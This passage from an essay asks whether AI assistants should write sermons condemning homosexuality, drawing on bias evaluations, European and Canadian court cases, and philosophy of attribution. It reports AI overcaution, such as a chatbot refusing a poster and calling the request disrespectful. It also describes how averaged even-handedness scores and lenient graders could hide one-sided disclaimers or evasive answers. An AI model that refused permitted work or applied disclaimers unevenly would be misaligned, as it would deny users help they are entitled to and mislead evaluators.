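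One finding applies more directly to the third draft. Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing which claims were false. A sermon filled with invented statistics about gay people and disease could be convincing, and the pastor might not catch the errors. This is a strong reason for an assistant to refuse to write that sermon, but it gives little support for refusing one that makes only theological claims.

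### What happens when people ask

The best-known complaints concern posters. In July 2025, as described earlier, ChatGPT refused to make Prata a poster calling homosexuality a sin but made posters against adultery and pornography. Prata adds that ChatGPT called her request "disrespectful" and suggested other wording, and that it also refused to make a poster critical of drag queens. This is one anecdote about an image request, and OpenAI has since replaced its models. An assistant could also refuse such a poster but still write the sermon, because a poster has no room for explanation or pastoral care.

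Anthropic's published instructions suggest that Claude would write the first two drafts. In a system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, Anthropic tells it to help by default and to refuse only if its answer carries a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A provocative or uncomfortable request doesn't meet that standard for refusal. Claude should therefore write a theological sermon on Romans 1 but refuse to write a call for executions.

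Instructions don't guarantee behaviour, but Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests in areas including bias. It also noted that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to over-elaborate when refusing, so a pastor whose request it refused might also have got a long explanation. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the results cover broad categories, so they don't show how often the models refuse to write sermons.

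### Would the affirming sermon get equal care?

A developer could write the traditional sermon and still favour one side by doing it badly. Anthropic has a method for detecting this in politics, which it describes in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The researchers give a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as persuasive essays for and against a policy. Another model then grades the answers in three ways:

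- whether the two answers are similarly helpful, in depth, evidence and persuasiveness
- whether each answer acknowledges opposing views
- whether the model refuses either request

The evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides similarly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3% and Grok 4 almost none. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, the later models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% and 95% on political neutrality.

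The ranking deserves some caution. Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading, though GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs checked for even-handedness. The topics came mainly from American politics, and each test stopped after one answer, while a pastor would normally ask for several revisions. The tests didn't include sermons, so the scores don't show how any of these models would treat Romans 1.

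The method would be easy to adapt. One request would ask for a sermon telling a conservative congregation that Paul forbids all same-sex acts, and the other for a sermon telling an affirming congregation that he condemned exploitation. Graders could compare how well each sermon uses the Greek, how moving its ending is, and whether the assistant interrupts it to say that other Christians disagree.

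Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the method, says that the scores for refusals and opposing views are averaged across each pair. An assistant that added a disclaimer to every traditional sermon and to no affirming one would therefore get the same average for opposing views as one that divided its disclaimers equally between the two. The comparison of helpfulness might reveal the difference, but only if the grader thought the disclaimer made the sermon worse. A tester interested in religion should therefore report the scores for each side separately.

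A grader can also mistake an evasive answer for a fair one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed even though one of them, while neutral in tone, didn't do what the user had asked. A grader could make the same mistake with an assistant that gave the Baptist a balanced essay on Romans 1 and the Episcopalian a finished sermon.

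Pairing requests from the two sides assumes that they deserve equal treatment. A gay critic could object that they don't, because only the traditional sermon condemns anyone's relationships. The objection has some merit, but it matters less if testers match the sermons by harshness. They would pair the mild traditional sermon with an affirming one that respectfully says conservative Christians have misread Paul. They would pair the sermon that calls gay people diseased with one that calls conservative Christians stupid and hateful by nature. An even-handed assistant would write both sermons in the first pair with equal skill and refuse to write either in the second.

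## Where have courts drawn the line between quoting scripture and condemning people?

Courts have judged people for both quoting scripture and composing their own condemnations, sometimes in the same trial. In March 2026, Finland's Supreme Court acquitted a politician over a picture of verses from Romans that she had posted, but convicted her over a pamphlet she had written against homosexuality.

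### The verses and the pamphlet

Prosecutors charged Päivi Räsänen, a medical doctor, Christian Democrat member of parliament and former interior minister, with agitation against a population group. The offence is making public a message that threatens, defames or insults a group because of a characteristic such as sexual orientation, and it carries a fine or up to two years in prison. The Supreme Court of Finland's *KKO:2026:27* (2026) deals with three counts.

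Count 3 concerned Räsänen's use of Bible verses. In 2019 her church, the Evangelical Lutheran Church of Finland, announced that it would support Helsinki Pride. She questioned on social media whether the decision was consistent with the Bible and attached an image of Romans 1:24–27. Prosecutors argued that she had called homosexuality shameful and sinful, and had therefore insulted gay people as a group.

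The judges acquitted her unanimously. They assessed her own words together with the verses and noted that she had taken "shame" and "sin" from the passage. She was criticizing church leaders in a current debate about how their church should interpret its scripture, and the judges wanted a high threshold for criminal law to intervene in such a debate. *Beyond Räsänen*, a post on the University of Turku's law faculty blog, similarly treats the message as a dispute within her church and not an attack directly on gay people.

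ZENIT's *Finland's Supreme Court Split Ruling* (2026) concludes that citing scripture in public debate is lawful in Finland. That slightly overstates the ruling, because the acquittal depended on whom the defendant was addressing and why. But the ruling protected her comment on the verses as well as the quotation.

Counts 1 and 2 concerned *Male and Female He Created Them*, a pamphlet Räsänen wrote in 2004 for a Lutheran foundation. Count 1 was against her and count 2 against Juhana Pohjola, the bishop responsible for publishing it online. In the pamphlet she called homosexuality a disorder of psychosexual development and a sexual deviation. The court convicted both defendants by three votes to two. *Finland's Supreme Court delivers verdict in Päivi Räsänen case* (Idema, 2026) puts Räsänen's fine at €1,800 and Pohjola's at €1,100. The foundation must pay €5,000, and the defendants must remove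 the unlawful passages from the internet.

The majority accepted that the pamphlet, like the post, contributed to a public debate. But they held that these claims were incorrect, insulting and likely to strengthen discriminatory attitudes. They thought Räsänen's medical training, her seat in parliament and the text's religious setting all increased the potential harm. Even so, they punished only the parts of the pamphlet that argued from her social and medical views, according to *Olosuhdetahallisuus solvaustyylisissä kiihottamisrikoksissa* (Nivala, 2026), a student thesis that cites the full judgment. The court also acknowledged that she had not incited violence.

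Paul Coleman of ADF International, the Christian legal group that backed Räsänen's defence, objects in Christianity Today's *Finland's Top Court Split on Christian Politician's Hate Speech Charges* (2026) that the pamphlet is older than the law used to convict her. But the Supreme Court of Finland pointed out in its press release that prosecutors did not charge her over the 2004 printing. The offence ran from November 2019 to January 2022, and she had shared the text again online after the police investigation began.

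First Things' *Päivi Räsänen and the Failure of Hate Speech Laws* makes a better criticism, arguing that the reasons for acquitting Räsänen over the post could also apply to the pamphlet, and that ordinary people can't be expected to find a boundary on which eleven judges disagreed. Only three of the eleven voted to convict. The majority would answer that the pamphlet made false medical claims and the post didn't. That is a real difference, but it still leaves writers to guess how insulting a false claim must be before it becomes a crime.

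The Finnish prosecutor told the Court of Appeal that citing the Bible was allowed but that Räsänen's interpretation of it was criminal, according to LifeSiteNews' *Finnish lawmaker convicted for 'insult' over church pamphlet critical of homosexuality*, which reprints a release from ADF International. The Supreme Court instead let Räsänen call homosexuality sinful in her own words, but punished her for calling it a disorder.

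The case may not be over. Christian Daily International's *Finnish politician takes battle over 'hate speech' to European Court* (2026) reports that Räsänen announced in July that she had applied to the European Court of Human Rights.

Even explaining a teaching can attract police attention. In March 2026 ZENIT reported that Icelandic police were assessing whether Jakob Rolland, a priest, had broken the country's ban on "conversion practices" by describing Catholic teaching on homosexuality in a radio interview. Rolland said he had simply explained what the Church teaches and that it rejects coercion. The police assessment was preliminary, far short of a conviction, and the law concerns attempts to change people, not insults.

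### A sermon in Sweden

In July 2003 Åke Green, a Pentecostal pastor on the Swedish island of Öland, preached about homosexuality to a congregation of about fifty. He quoted several biblical passages and then said in his own words that sexual abnormalities were a deep cancerous tumour in the whole of society. Prosecutors charged him with agitation against a group, a crime that in Sweden includes spreading statements that express contempt for people because of their sexual orientation. A district court sentenced him to a month in prison, but an appeal court acquitted him, and Sweden's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in November 2005.

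When Swedish lawmakers extended the offence to cover sexual orientation, they explained that merely quoting and discussing religious texts would remain legal, but using them to express contempt would not. The judges thought Green had gone beyond quotation and was guilty on an ordinary reading of the statute. They acquitted him because they expected the European Court of Human Rights to find that a conviction violated his freedom of religion and expression. He had been preaching to his own congregation on a biblical theme, and the judges held that even the remark about a tumour, read with the rest of the sermon, did not encourage or justify hatred.

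Green's language was at least as harsh as Räsänen's, so the wording alone doesn't easily explain the different results. Green spoke from a pulpit to fifty people, while anyone could read Räsänen's pamphlet online. Finland's judges also had later decisions from the European Court of Human Rights to consider.

The most important of these decisions is *Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012). In 2004 a group of men left leaflets in the lockers of a Swedish secondary school, calling homosexuality a "deviant sexual proclivity" that was morally destructive to society. Sweden's Supreme Court convicted them in 2006, the year after it acquitted Green. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions, partly because the pupils were at an impressionable age and could not decline the leaflets.

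An opinion piece in Gript opposing Räsänen's conviction cites *Vejdeland* and a similar Icelandic case, *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020), as reasons to think her application will probably fail. The word "deviant" links her pamphlet to the *Vejdeland* leaflets. But the Strasbourg judges could treat her case differently, because the men who left the leaflets were not arguing from scripture and nobody put her pamphlet in a child's locker.

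### An advertisement and four flyers in Saskatchewan

Two Canadian cases arose under Saskatchewan's Human Rights Code, which is not a criminal law. In 1997 Hugh Owens placed an advertisement in a Saskatoon newspaper, citing four biblical passages, including Leviticus 20:13 and Romans 1, without quoting them. After the citations, the advertisement showed an equals sign and two stick men holding hands inside a red circle with a line through it. Owens wrote almost nothing himself, but he composed a message by joining the references to the picture.

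A Saskatchewan human rights board held that a newspaper advertisement citing Bible passages against homosexuality exposed gay people to hatred. It ordered Owens, who placed the advertisement, and the newspaper to pay each of three complainants $1,500. The province's Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *Owens v. Saskatchewan* (2006). Justice Richards wrote that a reasonable reader would know that people interpret such passages in many ways, and that the same Bible teaches love and forgiveness. The advertisement also appeared during a public debate about gay rights. In that setting, even a reference to a verse that prescribes death did not amount to a call for hatred.

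William Whatcott used much more of his own wording. In 2001 and 2002 he delivered four flyers to homes in Saskatchewan. Two opposed any teaching about homosexuality in public schools and portrayed gay men as diseased and as a sexual danger to children. The other two reproduced a page of classified advertisements with his handwritten comments. One comment adapted Jesus's warning that anyone who causes a child to stumble would be better off drowned with a millstone around their neck.

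In *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that Whatcott's two flyers about schools broke the Saskatchewan Human Rights Code and that his two flyers with advertisements did not. The Court defined hatred narrowly, as extreme feelings of detestation and vilification. It said that simply reading or publishing a holy text could be hate speech only in unusual circumstances. Whatcott could still preach against same-sex activity and try to convert people, as long as he did not use hate speech to do it.

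The court also considered the churches' distinction between condemning acts and condemning people. Whatcott argued that he had attacked only conduct. The judges replied that a writer can't use that defense when he attacks sexual conduct closely tied to a group's identity in a way that exposes the group to hatred. They did not say that every condemnation of gay sex is an attack on gay people, and a sermon can call an act sinful without vilifying anyone.

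### Canada's repeal of the religious defence

Canadian criminal law has since changed. Section 319 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group. A subsection used to protect people who, in good faith, expressed an opinion on a religious subject or an opinion based on a belief in a religious text (Colsy, 2026, *Canadian Senate passes bill removing religious defence from hate speech law*). Bill C-9, the Combatting Hate Act, repealed that protection.

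The House of Commons gave Bill C-9 its final approval on 17 June 2026, according to Amundson (2026), in *Parliament passes Bill C-9 into law*. The bill became law the next day and has been in force since 18 July, according to Financial Express' *Canada passes 'anti-hate' law Bill C-9; Hindu group hails 'Swastika' clarification* (2026).

The Bloc Québécois, a Quebec party, proposed the repeal as an amendment because it wanted prosecutors to be able to charge people who disguise hateful statements as recitation of religious texts. Western Standard's *Parliament passes Bill C-9 as debate grows over hate speech* connects the repeal to a 2023 Montreal rally where an imam called for violence against Jews while reciting a Qur'anic prayer. Seven Jewish groups welcomed the new law, complaining in JNS's *Canada passes Combating Hate Act* that extremists have too often acted with impunity.

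Canada's Catholic bishops warned that clergy could face prosecution under Bill C-9 for upholding Church doctrine. Cardinal Frank Leo of Toronto asked senators to state explicitly that reading scripture, preaching and teaching do not amount to promoting hatred. The Senate passed the bill by 45 votes to 13 without such a protection (Amundson, 2026, *Religious speech protection in Bill C-9 fails to pass Senate*).

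Some critics exaggerate when they say the law makes it a crime to quote the Bible. Prosecutors still have to prove that a speaker wilfully promoted hatred, and someone who reads Romans 1 aloud in church normally has not done that. A defence matters only when a speaker's words otherwise meet the definition of the offence. But Leo's request was reasonable, because without explicit protection a nervous preacher has to rely on police and prosecutors to understand how high the threshold is. The law has been in force for less than three months, so courts have had little time to settle the point.

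### Bakers and other people's messages

None of these defendants was producing someone else's message on request, as an assistant does when it writes a sermon, though bakers in other cases have been asked to do so.

In March 2014 William Jack, a Christian from Colorado, asked three bakeries for cakes shaped like open Bibles. He wanted one to include the words "Homosexuality is a detestable sin", with a reference to Leviticus, and a picture of two grooms holding hands under a red X. The wording resembles the New Living Translation of Leviticus 18:22 but, like Prata's poster slogan, condemns homosexuality in general. He also wanted verses about God's love for sinners.

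All three bakeries refused to make the cakes as he described them. Marjorie Silva of Azucar Bakery agreed to bake the Bible shapes but not to write the message, and reportedly offered Jack icing and a pastry bag to write it himself. Colorado's civil rights agency rejected Jack's complaints of religious discrimination in 2015, because the bakers objected to the derogatory message, would have refused it to anyone, and were willing to serve Christian customers.

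Jack's complaints mattered in *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018), in which the US Supreme Court ruled for Jack Phillips, a baker who had declined to make a wedding cake for a gay couple. The majority thought Colorado had shown hostility to Phillips's religion, partly because it had respected the other bakers' objections of conscience but not his. Justice Kagan agreed with the result but thought the refusals differed in kind, because Silva would not have sold Jack's cake to anybody, while Phillips refused a gay couple a wedding cake that he would have sold to a man and a woman. Justice Gorsuch replied that Phillips, too, would have refused to make a cake celebrating a same-sex wedding for any customer, gay or straight.

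*Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018) was an easier case for the UK Supreme Court because the disputed words were written on the order. Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage" from a Belfast bakery. The bakery cancelled the order and refunded him because its Christian owners believed the slogan contradicted the Bible. Two lower courts held that the cancellation was discrimination.

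The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale found that the owners had objected to the message, not to Lee. They would have refused the same cake to a straight customer and would have sold Lee a different one. She also held that the law should not, without strong justification, force people to express a message they deeply disagree with. This applied even though few people would have attributed Lee's slogan to the bakery.

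### What an assistant can learn from these cases

The courts in Finland and Canada protected claims that God forbids an act, and punished claims that gay people are disordered, diseased or dangerous to children. Their rulings support distinguishing a sermon that calls same-sex acts sinful from one that calls gay people diseased, and an assistant can read the wording as well as a judge can. But the courts were deciding what to punish, not what anyone should help to write. Green's acquittal shows that a lawful sermon can still contain language that a developer has good reason to reject.

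An assistant lacks much of the other evidence that judges used. Räsänen's seat in parliament helped her on count 3, because it connected her post to public debate, but counted against her over the pamphlet, because it gave her claims more authority. An assistant usually doesn't know whether a user is a politician, a pastor or a student. It also can't tell whether a sermon will reach fifty people in a chapel or a large audience online. It can ask, but unlike a court it can't check the answer, and it has to respond before anyone has preached the sermon.

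Intent is just as hard to establish. To convict Räsänen, the Finnish judges had to find that she had realized her words were very probably insulting. Nivala shows that they inferred this from her education, her position as a politician, and the prosecutor's announcement of an investigation. For Pohjola they relied on the announcement alone, because he left the text online afterwards. Nivala finds this troubling, since police can open an investigation on mere suspicion. But it seems sound to hold someone more responsible after a warning, and this principle applies better to a developer than to its assistant. For example, a company has less excuse for its model's invented medical claims about gay people once it has learned that the model keeps making them.

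In *Whatcott*, the judges applied the Saskatchewan Code by asking what effect the flyers were likely to have on a reasonable person, regardless of what their author meant. An assistant could apply that test more easily than one that requires proof of intent, because it mainly involves reading the text and imagining its audience.

These laws also apply to publication, not drafting. In Nivala's reading, the Finnish judgment does not make anyone criminally liable merely for writing an insulting text. A pastor who receives a vicious draft in a private chat and deletes it has probably committed no offence in any of these countries. A developer's rules, however, apply when the model generates the words.

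### Legal limits and company rules

The table compares the laws in these cases with two developers' rules.

| Rule | What it forbids | Must the speaker intend it? | Does it cover an unpublished draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish Criminal Code | Public messages that threaten, defame or insult a group | Must realize that the words are very probably insulting | No |
| Swedish Penal Code | Spreading statements that threaten or express contempt for a group | Yes | No |
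| Canadian Criminal Code, section 319 | Promoting hatred, other than in private conversation | Yes | No |
| Saskatchewan Human Rights Code | Publications that expose a group to hatred | No | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Text that demeans or dehumanizes a protected group | No | Yes |
| Google's guidelines for Gemini | Text that dehumanizes a protected group or calls it inferior | No | Yes |

Criminal law generally forbids less than company rules do, and the difference is greatest in the United States. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court protected a Baptist church that had picketed a soldier's funeral with signs such as "God Hates Fags". The developers discussed here probably wouldn't let their assistants write such a sign for a picket. Finland's law is much closer to OpenAI's rule, since "insult" in the law and "demean" in the rule cover much of the same language.

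*Whatcott* shows why a company may be stricter than a state. Saskatchewan's Code originally also banned material that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity" of a group. The Supreme Court of Canada struck out those words because they restricted too much speech. The deleted words resemble OpenAI's ban on language that demeans people. But a government can fine a preacher for breaking such a ban anywhere he speaks, while OpenAI can only stop its own models from producing the language for him. He can still write the sermon himself or use another company's assistant, though he has fewer alternatives if every major developer adopts the same rule.

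A developer doesn't have to write a sermon just because it is legal. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not private companies. If a state tried to compel a developer to write one, the developer could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites for gay couples. But courts might not treat a chatbot's output as its developer's own expression, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of people has a weaker claim to a personal conscience than a family bakery does.

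Where discrimination law covers chatbots, it could still limit how a developer refuses requests. The bakery cases suggest testing a refusal by keeping the message the same and changing the customer. An assistant that declines to write "homosexuality is a detestable sin" on a poster for a Baptist, an atheist and a gay novelist alike is objecting to the message, but one that declines only when the user mentions being a Baptist is treating that person worse because of religion. Passing this test doesn't prove that the rule is fair, because a ban on one religion's message affects that religion's members far more than anyone else.

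Silva's offer of icing and a pastry bag is also a possible model for an assistant that doesn't want to write a condemnation. It could give the pastor the verses, the historical background and an outline, and leave him to write the condemnation. This works well for a poster, where the user has to supply only one sentence. But the pastor would have to write most of a twenty-minute sermon himself, and he might reasonably feel that the assistant had refused.

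## Does naming the speaker resolve the conflict or move it?

Many arguments for letting an assistant help with these texts rely on the claim that Leviticus, the Catholic Church or the pastor is condemning homosexual acts, and the assistant is only repeating or drafting the words. If that were enough, an assistant could do everything a conservative believer asks without itself demeaning gay people.

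### Four ways to name a speaker

An assistant can attribute a condemnation to a text ("Leviticus says"), to a tradition ("conservative Catholics hold"), to a persona ("speak as a Baptist pastor") or to the user, as it does when it ghostwrites a sermon.

Anyone can check an attribution to a text by opening the book. "Leviticus calls homosexuality an abomination" fails that check because the verse condemns sex between men. An attribution to a tradition is harder to check because the assistant supplies the wording. The Catechism settles what the Catholic Church teaches, but no such document defines what "conservative Catholics" believe, and no membership list identifies them.

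When an assistant attributes a view to an invented persona, there is almost nothing to check the attribution against. If it invents a Pastor Jim who blames gay people for the decline of the country, no real person can object that he never said it, and Baptists can object only that the character is a caricature. When the assistant ghostwrites a sermon, the named speaker is a real pastor who can read the draft before he adopts it. But the attribution usually appears only in the chat, because pastors don't want a sermon to open with a statement that the views are the pastor's.

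### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three of the roles that the word "speaker" covers. The animator produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say.

In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but Goffman lists many exceptions. Someone who reads out a deposition only animates it. An interpreter may translate a speech live for a speaker who is committed to every word but had someone else write it. Goffman was describing people, but he called the animator a "talking machine", and his terms suit chatbots fairly well.

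Goffman uses "principal" differently from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, where Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators and users. A user who asks Claude to quote Romans is a principal in Anthropic's sense, but in Goffman's sense the principal for the quotation is Paul. The table uses Goffman's sense.

| Request | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Romans 1:26–27 | Assistant | Paul and his translators | Paul |
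| Explaining Catholic teaching | Assistant | Assistant | The Church for the teaching; the assistant for the claim that the Church teaches it |
| Endorsing the teaching | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Composing a sermon for a persona | Assistant | Assistant, within the user's instructions | An imagined pastor |
| Composing a sermon for a real pastor | Assistant in the chat, pastor in the church | Assistant, with the pastor for whatever he specifies or rewrites | Pastor, once he adopts it |

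Composing makes the assistant an author even when the user is the principal. A pastor who asks for a sermon preaching the traditional teaching shares in the authorship because he has chosen the sermon's main sentiment. The assistant chooses nearly everything else, including whether to compare gay couples with gossips or with murderers. The pastor's share grows if he supplies a detailed outline or rewrites the draft.

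The pastor wouldn't be the author of sentences he has never seen, even if a language model only generates likely text and so can't choose anything. If the model can't be an author, the best remaining candidate is the developer, whose training made those sentences likely.

Attribution also affects the people it names. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies Goffman's roles to a conversation in which Ann repeats something her husband Don said. Ann voices the words but holds Don accountable for them as both author and principal. An assistant that writes a cruel sentence and attributes it to "conservative Catholics" does something worse, because it holds Catholics accountable for wording they never chose.

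### The case that attribution is enough

An assistant can report a belief without lying or taking a side, because reporting a belief is different from asserting it. "Southern Baptists believe that God forbids gay sex" is true whether or not God exists, and an atheist can say it without contradicting himself.

A defender of sermon-writing can extend this argument to composing, as Anthropic does in its rule on sincere assertions. On this view, an assistant drafting a sermon for a pastor is no more lying than an actor reciting lines. Interpreters, court clerks and speechwriters depend on the same reasoning, since few people could do these jobs if everyone assumed they believed whatever they said or wrote.

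If each draft counted as the assistant's own statement of belief, an honest assistant could write only what its developer was willing to defend. That would be bad for users of every faith, because a rabbi, an imam and an affirming priest couldn't all get help from the same product.

This is a good argument about lying and endorsement, but attribution can also let speakers make a point while seeming not to. The Open University uses Goffman's roles to analyse Martin Bashir's television interview with Diana, Princess of Wales. Bashir told her that "some newspapers" had suggested she was left largely to cope with her new status on her own. The attribution gave him some distance from a sensitive claim, but viewers still heard it. An assistant can similarly convey a claim while distancing itself from it if it writes "some people regard these relationships as disordered" when nobody has asked what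 those people think.

### Words that offend inside quotation marks

The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in "Slurring Words" (2013) that a slur can offend and alarm people even when the speaker only quotes it. In their view, a slur offends because people have prohibited the word, and quoting it breaks the prohibition too. In a summary of a more recent book, Stojnic and Lepore (2026) also observe that merely producing a slur is often taboo. They describe slurs as denigrating people purely for belonging to a group, including groups defined by religion or sexual orientation.

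If this is right, attribution can't make a slur harmless. A sermon that used an anti-gay slur would offend whether or not the assistant credited it to Pastor Jim.

However, the argument covers little of scripture. "Sodomites", in the Catholic bishops' translation of 1 Corinthians 6:9, is probably the closest thing to a slur in the English versions discussed here. "Abomination" is harsh, but a lecturer can repeat it without breaking a taboo. The same limit applies to sermons, since removing every slur from a sermon that calls gay people diseased would leave that claim in place.

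Critics of Anderson and Lepore reply that offending people differs from derogating them. They think a quoted slur may upset a listener but normally doesn't derogate the group, because the quotation marks keep the word's insulting content from taking effect. This distinction supports quoting scripture for a user who asks for it.

### Figleaves

The philosopher Jennifer Saul uses the term "figleaf" for something a speaker adds to an openly racist remark that makes listeners doubt whether the remark is racist. In *Racial Figleaves, the Shifting Boundaries of the Permissible*, Saul (2017) gives examples such as "I'm not a racist, but…" and "some of my best friends are black". She notes that figleaves exist in areas other than race.

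Saul's "mention figleaf" is the figleaf most relevant to attribution. When the broadcaster Glenn Beck interviewed Keith Ellison, a Muslim congressman, he said he felt like demanding that Ellison prove he was not working with America's enemies. Beck's defenders could then truthfully say that he had not made the demand. Saul accepts that people can mention racist remarks without being racist, but thinks many listeners could still reasonably conclude that Beck was racist.

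Saul is mainly worried about what happens after the conversation. Most people accept some version of the rule "don't be racist", so an openly racist remark normally makes them uncomfortable and pressures them to object. A figleaf gives them a reason not to object. Once nobody objects, the remark starts to seem like something a decent person might say, and eventually speakers can drop the figleaf. Slightly milder remarks also come to seem moderate. Her example is Donald Trump's call to ban Muslims from entering the United States, after which a ban on Syrians looked like the middle position in the Republican primary.

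If an assistant wrote "as a traditional pastor might put it" before a claim that gay people spread disease, the phrase could work as a figleaf. Saul defines figleaves by their function, not by the speaker's intention, so this would be true even if the assistant had added the phrase to be accurate.

But Saul's theory can't show that a mild traditional sermon is bigoted. Something counts as a figleaf only if the words it covers would otherwise be plainly unacceptable. A critic who dismisses "we love our gay neighbours" as a figleaf has already assumed that the rest of the sermon is bigotry, which the pastor denies. Saul also supports her account of shifting norms with political examples, not measurements of how labels affect readers. She acknowledges that figleaves work on some audiences but not others, and that the people a remark targets are much less likely to accept one.

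Jane Hill criticizes the popular belief that racism is entirely a matter of what individuals think and intend. People who ask only whether an assistant endorses a sermon it writes make a similar mistake. An assistant could have no opinion about gay people and still write something vicious about them.

### Borrowed authority

Attribution can also give a statement more force. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, calls this "outsourced authority". In one of her examples, a speaker replaces "Don't steal!" with "The Bible says, don't steal!" The speaker avoids the bluntness of a direct order, gains outside support for it, and hides their own responsibility, perhaps even from themselves. In another example, a castaway gives orders to fellow survivors by reciting a survival manual from memory.

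A father who responds to his son's coming out with "Leviticus calls it an abomination" is forbidding something, while a lecturer who says the same words to a class is only describing ancient law. The attribution is accurate in both cases, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the speaker is reporting a rule or imposing one.

Langton explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. When a speaker takes something for granted, listeners usually go along with it unless somebody objects. Someone who says "Even George could win" takes for granted that George is a weak candidate, and if nobody asks "What do you mean, *even* George?", the conversation continues as though he were. Langton thinks authority can arise in the same way. Someone who gives orders as though entitled to may gain the authority to do so when other people comply.

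This matters to gay people because speech with authority can rank a group as inferior. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Langton's earlier work give the example of a "Whites only" sign, which not only causes harm but also forbids black people to enter, ranks them as inferior and legitimates discrimination against them. The sign needs authority to do this, just as a tennis umpire can change the score by calling "fault" but a passer-by can't. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Langton applies this to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper in Nazi Germany, whose apparent government backing affected what it could do to Jews.

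Most people who insult minorities have no official position. The philosopher Ishani Maitra argued that they can acquire authority anyway, for example when bystanders stay silent. In *The Authority of Hate Speech*, Langton draws on Maitra's work to argue that listeners who accept a speaker's presumed authority can help hate speech rank people and create norms.

Maitra's account, in which bystanders' silence gives a speaker authority, fits a private chat with an assistant poorly because there are no bystanders. It fits a church better, but a congregation may stay silent only out of good manners, and a preacher already has authority from his office. Barnes (2023), in *Who Do You Speak For?*, thinks the idea fails online too, where a target may receive hundreds of abusive messages from strangers. He argues that these messages gain authority because the senders' shared language makes them seem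 to speak for a group. If one model gave thousands of preachers the same phrase about gay people, the phrase might likewise seem to come from a whole community. However, Barnes was writing about direct abuse and didn't consider sermons.

An assistant may have some authority of its own, because many users treat it as knowledgeable. Langton notes that a doctor's knowledge is enough to turn a statement into a prescription. If a boy tells an assistant that he likes another boy and asks what he should do, "The Bible forbids it" will sound like advice. If he had asked what Leviticus 18:22 says, the same sentence would be only information.

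Langton's account counts against the assumption that naming a speaker always makes a condemnation milder. "God calls this an abomination" is much more forceful than "I think this is wrong", at least to someone who believes in God. But her account doesn't show that every condemnation backed by scripture is unjust. "The Bible says to feed the hungry" borrows authority in the same way, and Langton allows that speech can create good norms as well as bad ones.

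### When the label comes off

A sermon is useful to a pastor only if he can preach it without the assistant's label. Goffman observed that listeners commonly take a bare statement as the speaker's current belief. The congregation will therefore take the sermon as the pastor's own view. They aren't deceived about what he believes, because he has adopted the text, but they may wrongly think he wrote it.

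Persona text is more likely to mislead because no real person adopts it. A user could ask an assistant for Pastor Jim's sermon, delete the request and post only the result. Some readers might take it for a real pastor's words, and others for the assistant's opinion. Sharing makes this worse because people on social media have no stable rule about whether sharing a post means endorsing it, a point Barnes cites from the philosopher Regina Rini. When many friends share the same story, its readers tend to stop noticing the ambiguity.

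The assistant has no reliable way to prevent this. OpenAI acknowledges that when an operator builds an application on its models, the assistant can't know how its output relates to what the end user sees. Operators can also insert messages under the assistant's name that it didn't write, so even a genuine record of a conversation may credit it with someone else's words.

An assistant can make its explanations harder to misuse by naming the speaker in the sentences themselves. "The Church teaches that these acts are wrong" still names the speaker when someone copies it, whereas a heading like "Catholic view" is easy to leave out. This doesn't work for a sermon, because it would no longer be a sermon if every claim began with "traditional Baptists would argue."

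These philosophical theories can't establish how often readers attribute a persona's words to the assistant or to the company that made it. Goffman, Saul and Langton published these works before ChatGPT existed, and none of them measured how readers assign responsibility for a chatbot's text.

### Libraries, teachers and novelists

Defenders of attribution have a strong reply to all these objections. Libraries lend hateful books, and history teachers assign Nazi speeches. If naming the speaker can't excuse an assistant for quoting a condemnation, it apparently can't excuse librarians and teachers for sharing these works either.

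The reply works well against anyone who would stop an assistant from quoting or explaining the traditional teaching. It works less well for composing, because a librarian only lends a hateful sermon that someone else wrote, while an assistant writes a new one on request.

When a novelist writes a sermon for a character who rages against gay people, sensible readers don't assume the novelist agrees with him. An assistant that helps with such a novel deserves the same freedom, including the freedom to make the preacher persuasive. But a novel also has other characters, such as the preacher's gay daughter, and shows what the sermon does to her. A user who asks for the sermon alone, labeled as fiction, is asking for a text that a real preacher could deliver.

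Speechwriters are the closest comparison to an assistant that writes sermons, and they are sometimes blamed for what they write. If a speechwriter drafted a call for mob violence, few people would excuse her on the grounds that the politician chose the topic and read out the words. But we usually excuse a speechwriter who drafts a tax speech she disagrees with. She is the author and not the principal in both cases, so the difference must lie in what she wrote.

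### Two sermons

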